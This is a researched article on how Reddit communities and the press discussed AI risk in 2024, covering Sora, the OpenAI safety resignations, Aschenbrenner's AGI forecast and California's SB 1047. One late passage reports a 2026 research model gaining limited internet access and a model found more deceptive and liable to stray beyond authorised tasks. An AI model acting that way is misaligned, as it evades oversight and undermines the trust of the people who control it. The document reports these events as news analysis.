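# Reddit discussion of AI risk in 2024

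## The three subreddits, and the reaction to Sora in February 2024

Reddit is a discussion website divided into topical forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". In 2024 its users argued about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including lost jobs, faked videos, biased software and the possibility that people might lose control of an AI far more capable than themselves. Three subreddits, r/singularity, r/OpenAI and r/ControlProblem, regularly discussed these risks, and their arguments followed the news. In February OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed a video generator called Sora. Two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May. In June a former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on how soon AI might overtake people. California's legislature considered an AI safety bill, SB 1047, over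 the summer, and in September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

### How Reddit ranks opinion

Under Reddit's *Content Policy*, users create, run and populate the forums. A user starts a thread by posting a link, a picture or text. Others comment on the post and on each other's comments. Anyone with an account can upvote a post or comment to raise it on the page, or downvote it to lower it. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules and remove posts and comments that break them.

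The highly voted comments in a busy thread, which readers usually see first, are a poor guide to the views of the forum as a whole. The votes come from people who chose to join, happened to see the thread and bothered to click. A comment posted in the first hour will be seen by more people than a better one posted the next day. An upvote for a joke counts the same as one for an argument, and a minority view can end up too low in the thread for most readers to see, even when many members share it.

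Most members also write nothing. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits, posted between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. The largest share, 6,797 comments by 2,674 people, came from r/singularity, which then had more than 955,000 members. The r/singularity commenters in the sample therefore amounted to less than 0.3% of its membership. The keyword search will have missed some comments, but even if the true number of commenters was ten times as high, more than 97% of members wrote nothing.

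### The three forums

The name r/singularity refers to the technological singularity, a hypothetical moment when AI passes human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. In late April 2024, the description beside the forum's posts said that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would arrive in the near future, and that people ought to act deliberately so that it benefits humanity. The posting rules were to stay on topic, prefer discussion, not advertise, and be respectful. The forum had 2,264,966 subscribers at that point, more than twice as many as in mid-2023, and The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a directory entry, put the number at roughly 4.0 million by July 2026.

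Evidence of the forum's usual stance on risk is thin. The same April page lists 22 posts from only about 21 hours, and their mood is mostly expectant. One shared a forecast by the commentator David Shapiro that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive that year. Another user looked forward to an AGI that would sort a lifetime of photographs. A third asked whether a start-up's plan to pay artists royalties would stop "luddites" from being angry. Users also worried about the privacy of brain data and about companies that know everything about their users, but the visible text contains no warning that people could lose control of AI. A user of the forum LessWrong who writes as Convolutions remembered r/singularity as one of the "traditionally very accelerationist communities", meaning those that want AI developed as fast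 as possible, and thought it had become much more concerned with safety over the previous six months. That comment is one person's impression and is undated, though it existed by April 2025.

Members of r/OpenAI discuss the company and its products. No record of the forum's size or posting rules in 2024 has been found. The sample that Qi and colleagues gathered in 2023 includes 1,177 r/OpenAI comments by 736 people, about a sixth of r/singularity's total. A machine-written summary from May 2024 describes users who tested GPT-4o, a new OpenAI model, on logic puzzles and were disappointed, users who thought it was worse at programming than its competitors, and jokes about people trying to marry ChatGPT. If that summary is representative, members were customers comparing their experiences with the products, and AI risk came up when OpenAI made news about it.

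r/ControlProblem was the smallest of the three subreddits and had the firmest position. It exists to discuss the control problem, which is how to make sure that a future AI smarter than its makers does people good. According to its Reddit description, an AI indifferent to human well-being could cause human extinction while gathering resources or protecting itself, and extinction or worse is the default outcome if nobody solves the problem. Newcomers had to read at least one introductory text before posting. Moderators did not welcome posts that claimed to have solved the problem or dismissed it as a non-issue. The subreddit had 21,816 subscribers in a snapshot taken between September 2024 and February 2025, roughly a hundredth of r/singularity's number in April.

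Rules like these determine much of what a reader will find. Fear of extinction is close to a condition of membership on r/ControlProblem, so its prevalence there is not evidence of what Reddit users in general thought. The rule still allowed some doubt. One poster in the snapshot suggested that an AGI might be aligned by default, meaning it would pursue what people intended without special effort, since even an office chatbot does not take an instruction like "don't be an ass" literally. The poster then asked what they had missed. Another poster, a film-maker who wanted to write a realistic AI catastrophe, complained that hardly anyone outside this "bubble" cared about AI safety.

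### What survives of the discussions

Some threads from 2024 survive as saved pages. Journalists quoted a few more, and academics analysed small batches of comments. For much of the rest, the source is AINews, a daily newsletter that summarised AI discussion on Reddit, Twitter and the chat service Discord. Its recaps need careful handling. The issue of 15 May 2024, AI News' *Not much happened today* (2024), credits all its recaps to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus and prints the best of four attempts. It drew on seven subreddits, including r/singularity and r/OpenAI but not r/ControlProblem. The editors added that their collection of comments now worked but "has lots to improve".

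A recap of this kind is reasonable evidence that a post existed and of what its title was about. It is weak evidence of what the commenters thought, because the model may have seen only some of the comments and because phrases such as "fueling speculation" are the model's own. At least one recap, on the May resignations, also contains a factual error. The AINews issue on the Sora launch, which XAGI Labs' *Sora pushes SOTA* reprints in condensed form, summarises 10,550 Discord messages, with no sign of a Reddit recap.

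### What OpenAI showed

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI published videos, up to a minute long, that its Sora model had made from written descriptions. The public could not yet use the model, and in October company staff explained the delay on Reddit. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes how Sora works. The method first compresses video into a smaller numerical form and cuts that into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. To make a new video, the model starts from patches of random noise and a text prompt, and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts what the clean patches should be. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

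OpenAI's researchers concluded from these clips that larger video models were a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. Nobody had programmed three-dimensional space into Sora, yet people and objects often stayed consistent as the camera moved and often persisted after they left the frame. A painter's strokes remained on the canvas, and when a prompt mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora generated the game's world and a player moving through it. The researchers conceded that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that eaten food did not always show a bite. On the launch page, OpenAI (2024) went further and called the ability to simulate the real world "an important milestone for achieving AGI", so the company itself presented Sora as a step towards AGI from the first day.

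### What Reddit users made of it

The best evidence of the Reddit reaction is *Sora OpenAI's Prelude*, a short workshop paper by Hadi Mogavi, Wang and colleagues (2024). They copied by hand 602 comments from r/OpenAI and 745 from r/blender, a forum for users of the 3D graphics program Blender, all dated 16 to 23 February. The first author then read the comments using Atlas.ti, a program for labelling text, and identified themes in what people expected to use Sora for and what worried them about its arrival. The team presented this as a quick first pass, with fuller coding to follow.

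Hopeful users expected video to become cheap to make. They thought small businesses would animate their product photographs and small teams would build game worlds they could not previously afford. Teachers could show ancient Egypt or a physics experiment. One commenter expected a new wave of artists among people who had stories to tell but no way to film them. Another thought that watching a film starring oneself could be normal in five years.

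Most of the worries were about creative work. A school leaver about to study 3D modelling was "absolutely terrified that my education might be worthless". Another user feared that the creative industry might disappear and that other trades might disappear with it. Some objected more to the software's admirers than to the software itself. One commenter thought these admirers treated the creative process as "a problem to be overcome rather than the entire point". Another complaint was that an artist in a production team has to be able to repeat and adjust a result, while someone typing prompts depends on luck. One user raised the issue of bias, observing that image generators gave most Indians European features because the internet has too little South Asian digital painting to learn from.

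The paper's abstract names disinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake videos of real people) as the chief concern, yet the findings mention disinformation only in a closing paragraph and quote no comment about either. Some users very probably raised the subject, but the published evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for anxiety about jobs.

Other limits matter more. The paper gives no count for any theme, so readers can't tell whether fear of unemployment was more common than delight at cheap video. More than half the comments (55%) come from r/blender, whose members had an obvious professional stake, and the quotations aren't labeled by subreddit. The researchers chose the two subreddits for having the most posts and comments about Sora, but they publish no figures for the subreddits they didn't choose. The data doesn't include r/singularity.

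The findings don't include fear of losing control of AI, though some people on r/OpenAI may still have had it. The second research question was about concerns over Sora's "integration", so comments about superintelligence could easily have fallen outside its scope or been too rare to form a theme in a first reading. The paper does support the conclusion that a good deal of these users' discussion of Sora was about who would still have work.

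*Sora is Incredible and Scary* (Zhou, Choudhry and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of X, formerly Twitter, found similar concerns. It analysed 292 comments under four popular posts: two with Sora videos, one comparing Sora with the image generator Midjourney, and one by an artist who accused Midjourney of copying. Commenters again expected upheaval in film and other creative work. They also feared fabricated court evidence, pornography and election propaganda. They accused OpenAI of taking artists' work without consent, doubted the safety promises of a company that wanted profits, and asked how much electricity the videos consumed. Many wanted a law requiring publishers to label AI content, but others replied that people would crop the label out. A few comments were more metaphysical, and one commenter wondered whether we already live in a simulation. Loss of control over AI is again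 missing from the concerns listed.

Zhou and colleagues say that their commenters raised a wider range of concerns than those in the Reddit study. The difference may come more from the choice of posts than from the two sites. A thread started by an artist complaining about copying will draw comments about copyright. The team also discarded short remarks such as "this is great", keeping 139 of the nearly 10,000 comments under OpenAI's own post, which would tend to reduce the share of simple praise. Reddit users had their own reason to care about training data, whether or not they knew it, because Reuters reported in February that Google would pay about $60 million a year to train AI on Reddit threads, and OpenAI signed its own licensing deal in May.

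The bluntest statements of doom from that week come from TikTok rather than Reddit. In the Fortune newsletter *OpenAI's Sora has left AI experts either enthused or skeptical*, Lazzaro (2024) described TikTok users who rarely posted about technology but were now frightened. "I give humans 5 more years tops," one wrote. Quotations picked from a reporter's own feed cannot show how common the fear was, but they do show that talk of humanity's end had reached people with no particular interest in AI. This makes it less likely that Reddit's AI forums were free of such talk.

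No thread from February 2024 has turned up in which r/singularity users read Sora as a sign that AGI was nearer, though that subreddit is the obvious place to look. Older data give only a rough idea of what to expect. In the comments that Qi and colleagues collected from across Reddit up to June 2023, the largest topic was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent. AGI, art and job automation were also in the top ten, but none of the ten was specifically about AI escaping human control. However, those topics covered only 29% of the comments, and the researchers chose the topic labels themselves.

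In September 2025 OpenAI launched a Sora app that let people insert themselves into short videos. This partly bore out the commenter who had predicted that people would be able to star in their own films within five years. Six months later the company announced that it would close the service, which Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported was using a great deal of scarce computing power. The app and website shut on 26 April 2026. The research team continued to work on world simulation, but for robotics, and in October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring the model back.

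## The resignations of Sutskever and Leike in May 2024

On 14 May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which it had set up ten months earlier to find out how people could control a superintelligence. The day before, the company had unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users in a lifelike voice, and AI News' *GPT-4o* (2024) had called it the new state of the art in everything. On the evening of the 14th, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, was leaving. Sutskever wrote on X that he trusted OpenAI to build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" and that he was going to a project that was personally meaningful to him. Within hours Jan Leike, the team's other leader, announced his departure with the words "I resigned", as reported in *OpenAI's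 leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024).

In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, giving only vague reasons. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's return, the company reinstated him, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the affair.

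### What Reddit users guessed

The surviving evidence of Reddit's reaction is one press report, Daily Dot (2024), and a few machine-written recaps. No thread about the resignations has turned up from r/singularity, r/OpenAI or r/ControlProblem. The press report quotes two r/singularity users and summarises what others there were wondering, but it gives no vote counts, so it doesn't show how many people agreed.

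One of the two, u/Analog_AI, thought that the top people in AI safety were quitting "or perhaps being squeezed out", and that this was not good news. Other posters wondered whether Sutskever and Leike had left because some of OpenAI's policies did not fit its mission of developing safe AI. The company had softened its ban on military uses of its technology, and it had lobbied against open source, meaning the release of AI models for anyone to download and modify.

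The other quoted user, u/Mirrorslash, blamed "all the above" and rejected the rival theory that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. The user said the rumour of "AGI achieved internally" helped the company by making it look impressive and frightening the public, which built "momentum for regulatory capture", where large firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The user expected Microsoft and OpenAI to try to stop everyone else from benefiting from AGI.

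The remaining explanation, that Sutskever had seen something alarming, is much better documented on X than on Reddit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who normally ridiculed people afraid of AI, asked there in November 2023 "what did Ilya see?", and Elon Musk replied that something must have scared Sutskever. Hetzner called the question a common refrain among people who follow AI. It came back in May, when one X user quoted by Daily Dot asked "what did he see???" and another argued that people don't just leave a company on track to build the most important technology in history. A third X user suggested instead that the two men held equity and stood to gain financially from a smooth exit at a quiet moment. The report quotes no Reddit user who believed in an alarming discovery, but u/Mirrorslash's denial of a secret AGI suggests that the idea was familiar on r/singularity.

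### The recap of 15 May

AI News, in its Reddit recap for 14 and 15 May, reported that Leike resigned and tweeted concerns about "whatever is going on behind the scenes". It also described a screenshot on r/singularity in which he expressed unease about OpenAI's internal dynamics. If this account were right, Leike would have criticised the company on the night he left.

Leike did not write the phrase about events behind the scenes. Hetzner and Daily Dot both reproduced his post as only "I resigned". The Decoder (2024) reported that he gave no reason, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #64*, a weekly digest of AI news written at the time, also reported that he left with only those two words. The phrase may come from the title that a Reddit user gave the thread, which the language model then included as part of the tweet. Without the thread, this is a guess, though it is hard to see where else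 a model summarising Reddit would have found the words.

The mistake matters because it presented what was probably a Reddit user's suspicion as testimony from the head of the team. The recap's treatment of Logan Kilpatrick has a milder version of the same problem. Kilpatrick, who had left OpenAI in March and now worked at Google, replied to Leike with "Keep fighting the good fight", and the recap presents this as a hint of further internal drama. He did not explain the remark when Daily Dot asked.

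Human reporters also made mistakes. Daily Dot put Sutskever's announcement on Wednesday, although the post it embedded is dated Tuesday, and a later Fortune article wrongly dated Leike's resignation to Friday. The recap's mistake was more serious than a wrong date because it misstated what a central figure said, and readers could only notice by checking the original post.

Later recaps contain little about the resignations. The one for 15 and 16 May, in AI News' *Cursor reaches >1000 tok/s* (2024), mentions that the safety resignations raised concerns about OpenAI's "direction and priorities", without naming a user or subreddit. The issue of 17 May covers Leike's public explanation in its Discord summary but has no Reddit item about it, so r/singularity's reaction to the explanation is unknown.

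### What came out between 17 and 21 May

Leike explained his resignation on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research. The company reassigned the roughly 25 remaining people.

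Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended OpenAI's record and emphasized testing, close feedback and "empirical understanding". They wrote that they did not yet know when future systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), which collects the statements from that week, found nothing in the longer statement that was new or that answered Leike.

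That Friday, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper also explained why former staff had said so little. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked people to sign when they left. Many employees received more of their pay in a form of equity, called profit participation units, than in salary. The paperwork they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose even the units they had already earned. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, and nobody Piper spoke to had given the line much thought. But the document they received on quitting also forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public information, or to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who signed still might not get the money, because they could sell their units only at events run by OpenAI, which could exclude them.

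Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AGI safety and quit in April, refused to sign the agreement. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change the agreement of any former employee who asked. A few days later, the company told its staff that it would rewrite the documents, according to a source of Mowshowitz's.

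In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". On 21 May 2024, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never got anything close to that. It received a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas.

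The pledge was looser than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth. The AI safety researcher Zack Stein-Perlman pointed out that the pledge was also a share of the computing power OpenAI owned in July 2023. The company was buying chips fast, and if its computing power had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would have been about 0.25% of the total four years later. If most of the promised computing power was due in the final year, OpenAI had not strictly broken the pledge by May 2024, but it had disbanded the team that was supposed to receive it.

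### How the guesses held up

Of the explanations on Reddit, u/Analog_AI's was the best supported. Leike and Kahn's sources both said that the Superalignment team could not get what it needed, and the team lost its remaining independence as soon as its leaders left. In April, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, accusing them of leaking information. Departures continued after May, and in August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained.

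"Squeezed out" can also suggest a deliberate purge, but the evidence for that is weaker. Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman in November, which would fit a punishment of Sutskever's side. One disagreed and said the shortage had troubled the team from the start. If that source is right, the more likely cause is that research that doesn't lead to a product loses the competition for scarce chips. Some commentators on X had already suggested this, including Arthur Breitman, who thought a change in priorities had left safety teams without staff or chips. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI was simply short of resources, given how easily it raised money, and thought a culture clash explained the facts better. The two accounts overlap, since a company that can afford both products and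 safety research but keeps refusing the safety team has shown that it values products more.

Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret than Leike's. Kahn's sources said that he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement and had no part in directing the team after November. Without him, the team had no one with enough standing to argue for its share of computing power. His farewell was warm, but he may have been bound by the exit agreement's ban on criticism. Nothing public showed whether he had signed it. Lukas Gloor, a commenter on LessWrong, observed that such a ban would explain silence but not praise. He thought Sutskever either had given in to pressure or was not very worried about where OpenAI was going.

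Nothing that emerged in May supports the idea that Sutskever and Leike resigned over military work or lobbying against open source. Leike listed the subjects he thought OpenAI was neglecting, and neither was among them. He did list security and confidentiality, and someone who wants an AI company to guard its secrets more closely is unlikely to resign because it opposed giving models away. The posters may have been right to object to both policies, but they seem to have attributed their own grievances to Leike.

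u/Mirrorslash's denial that a secret AGI lay behind the resignations has held up, as no evidence of one appeared. The May disclosures don't settle the user's other claim, that OpenAI talked up the danger to win favourable rules, because it concerns motive. But they do make such cynicism easier to understand, since OpenAI had said publicly that superintelligence might lead to human extinction and then withheld chips from the people studying how to prevent it. Colin Fraser, a commentator who doubted the danger, argued on X that the company needed a figurehead for Superalignment who would show that it took the threat seriously without asking for much money. Leike's position counts against the view that the fear was only marketing, because he still called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor" after he had quit and while he was attacking his former employer.

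By the end of the month, the theory that Sutskever had seen something looked weaker. Leike described a long disagreement about priorities rather than a shocking discovery. If Sutskever had not worked at OpenAI since November, he was also unlikely to have discovered anything there in the spring. He might still have seen something before the board's vote, and Hetzner recalled a Reuters report from that time that linked Altman's dismissal to a secret project on AI reasoning. A simpler explanation was available by then. Sigal Samuel of Vox, citing people familiar with the company, reported that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman personally, in a process one of them compared to dominoes falling one by one. Neither of the surviving Reddit comments mentions Altman.

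### Reddit's own deal with OpenAI

On 16 May, between Leike's resignation and his explanation of it, OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #65* (2024), Reddit would make its posts, including new ones, available to ChatGPT and other OpenAI products. In return, OpenAI would buy advertising on Reddit and supply AI features for the site. The deal covered the posts on r/singularity in which users were speculating about OpenAI's motives.

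Accounts differ on how users reacted to this. The recap in AI News' *Chameleon* (2024) reports discussions that raised concerns about data privacy and Reddit selling its users' writing. Mowshowitz thought a hostile response from users was one of the main risks for Reddit, but he noted a "curiously quiet reaction". Both accounts could easily be true. The recap would have included a complaint whether ten people or ten thousand made it, while Mowshowitz was looking for the kind of revolt that would worry Reddit's management. His account is one observer's impression from the first week, but it is still the better guide to the scale of the protest because the recap contains no information about scale.

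### Later evidence

Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, before the end of May, and Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike* describes him as continuing his alignment research there. This fits his complaint, since he had objected to OpenAI's priorities, not to building advanced AI. He later became more hopeful about the technical problem. In an essay summarised in Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike*, he argued that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable. His plan is to align an AI somewhat short of superintelligence and then have it do thousands of researcher-years of alignment work in a few months. The commentator summarising the essay called this the best hope, but objected that it needs an AI that is both simple enough to align fully and clever enough to be useful. Sutskever's personally meaningful project turned out to be Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded in June 2024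 to build a safe superintelligence and no other product. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that he had seen something so frightening that he wanted to stop.

Both critics and defenders of OpenAI can point to its conduct in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and gave its own account of that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and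 The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These events are only indirect evidence about how OpenAI treated its safety staff two years earlier. A user who sided with Leike in 2024 could point out that the September pause began after a model had already got onto the internet, and that OpenAI had broken up the team it created to prepare for more dangerous systems. A defender could answer that the company delayed a release to meet a safety bar, as Altman and Brockman had said it would. The shelved model is the better evidence for the defence, because OpenAI held back a flagship product over an alignment test, which is close to what Leike had asked for when he left.

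## Situational Awareness and SB 1047, June to September 2024

Two very different proposals for government policy on advanced AI appeared in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April, argued in his essay "Situational Awareness" that the US government would have to take charge of building it. SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have left development to companies and let the state's Attorney General sue those that were careless about catastrophic risks.

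### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which the company regarded as leaking. On 4 June he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it. The fund is poor evidence for or against his forecast. Readers had reason to be suspicious, since an investor in AI gains when others come to believe AGI is close, but a sincere believer would invest too.

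Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible." In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner reached the date by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold (the square root of ten). Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, were adding another half. Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's record, that these gains multiply. Together they make a tenfold gain each year. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so four years of this growth would make a 10,000-fold gain by 2027, with computing power and algorithms each contributing a factor of 100.

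Aschenbrenner then added what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples include training it on people's ratings of its answers and letting it write out its reasoning. He expected the largest gains of this kind to come from turning chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

Predicting AGI from a 10,000-fold increase requires a further assumption. The essay compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and infers that another equal multiplication will produce an equal jump. But school ages don't measure capability on a uniform scale, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the next jump ends at a working researcher. In August, Kannegieter (2024) complained more generally in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

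Aschenbrenner thought that once AGI existed, hundreds of millions of copies could do AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. He doubted that any private company could keep such a system safe or protect it from Chinese spies. He expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China.

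### What is known of the Reddit reaction

No Reddit user's opinion of the essay has turned up, so it is unknown whether users of the three forums believed the trend lines, distrusted the fund or objected to a race with China. The remaining evidence is a machine-written Reddit recap for 4 and 5 June in AI News' *5 small news items* (2024), which again left out r/ControlProblem. The recap lists a post about Aschenbrenner's firing and another about a New York Times article in which OpenAI insiders warned of a "reckless" race for dominance. The essay appears only elsewhere in the issue, in the editors' introduction and the Twitter summary.

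According to the recap, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner "after warning the board about cybersecurity vulnerabilities that China could exploit". A reader would naturally conclude that he was fired for the warning. The recap omits the company's accusation of leaking and doesn't attribute a view to any user. It is decent evidence that Aschenbrenner's complaint about security reached Reddit, but it shows little else.

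AI News' *Francois Chollet launches $1m ARC Prize* (2024), the issue for 10 and 11 June, mentions neither Aschenbrenner nor the essay in its Reddit section. Its editors remarked that the podcast on which Aschenbrenner had predicted AGI in 2027 had since interviewed François Chollet, an AI researcher who thought the current path would not lead to AGI. The two disagree partly about what AGI means. Chollet's prize defined it as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems, which is a different test from doing an engineer's job.

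By contrast, members of OpenAI's developer forum discussed work in the thread *Situational-awareness.ai, a brief writeup by Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The forum's members build software with the company's models, so they can't stand in for Reddit users. One member expected AI to displace any job that involves managing meaning, even visual meaning, and compared this to one excavator operator replacing three labourers with shovels, who might find more specialised jobs or be laid off. Someone in the thread also commented that nothing "close to revolutionary" had appeared so far.

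### The forecast in late 2026

Measured by data centres, growth in computing power has closely matched Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. If outside estimates are right that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, growth of half an order of magnitude a year would put the biggest training runs of late 2026 at roughly 10^27. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than a tenth of what the trend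 implies for a frontier model. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a boom in data centres need not mean equally large training runs.

Better algorithms may have made up the difference, and Kaplan thinks they have accounted for most recent progress. Researchers disagree about how fast they improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, nearly twice Aschenbrenner's estimate of 3.2-fold. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, for a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

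The gap compounds over four years. With Aschenbrenner's 100-fold gain from computing power, sixfold annual algorithmic progress gives a total gain of about 130,000-fold, while 1.9-fold annual progress gives about 1,300-fold. His forecast of 10,000-fold lies between them. The low figure is probably too low for the largest models, since Patel and Han's training runs used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and covered only pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Even so, his forecast could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which makes it hard to confirm by arithmetic alone.

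Capabilities are a more direct test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. That fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that unhobbling would add to the gains from scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by 2026 the testing organisation METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on long tasks, near the limit of what METR could measure.

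Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is messier than benchmarks. Naam compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. By that ratio, a model with a benchmark score of 33 hours would manage tasks of about an hour in OpenAI's actual work. Naam criticizes extrapolations of METR's chart and a later scenario called *AI 2027*, so the figures don't affect Aschenbrenner's counting of orders of magnitude, but they are relevant to whether a model can do a researcher's job.

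Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year left. It looks far less extreme than it did in June 2024, mainly because the debate is now about how much of an AI researcher's work models already do. Outsiders can't easily settle that question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

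### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener's bill assumed much less about the future than the essay did. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered new versions of those models if the fine-tuning (adjusting a trained model with more data) used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

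The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

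SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

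The Attorney General would have enforced all this in the civil courts. A developer could be fined only if a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation, so a developer that had spent $100 million on that computing power could pay up to $10 million the first time. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and could ask a court to order compliance even when nobody had been hurt.

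One clause of SB 1047 addressed the kind of exit agreement that had embarrassed OpenAI in May. It prohibited developers from using terms of employment to stop staff from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The clause covered only reports to those officials, not public criticism.

### The argument over the bill

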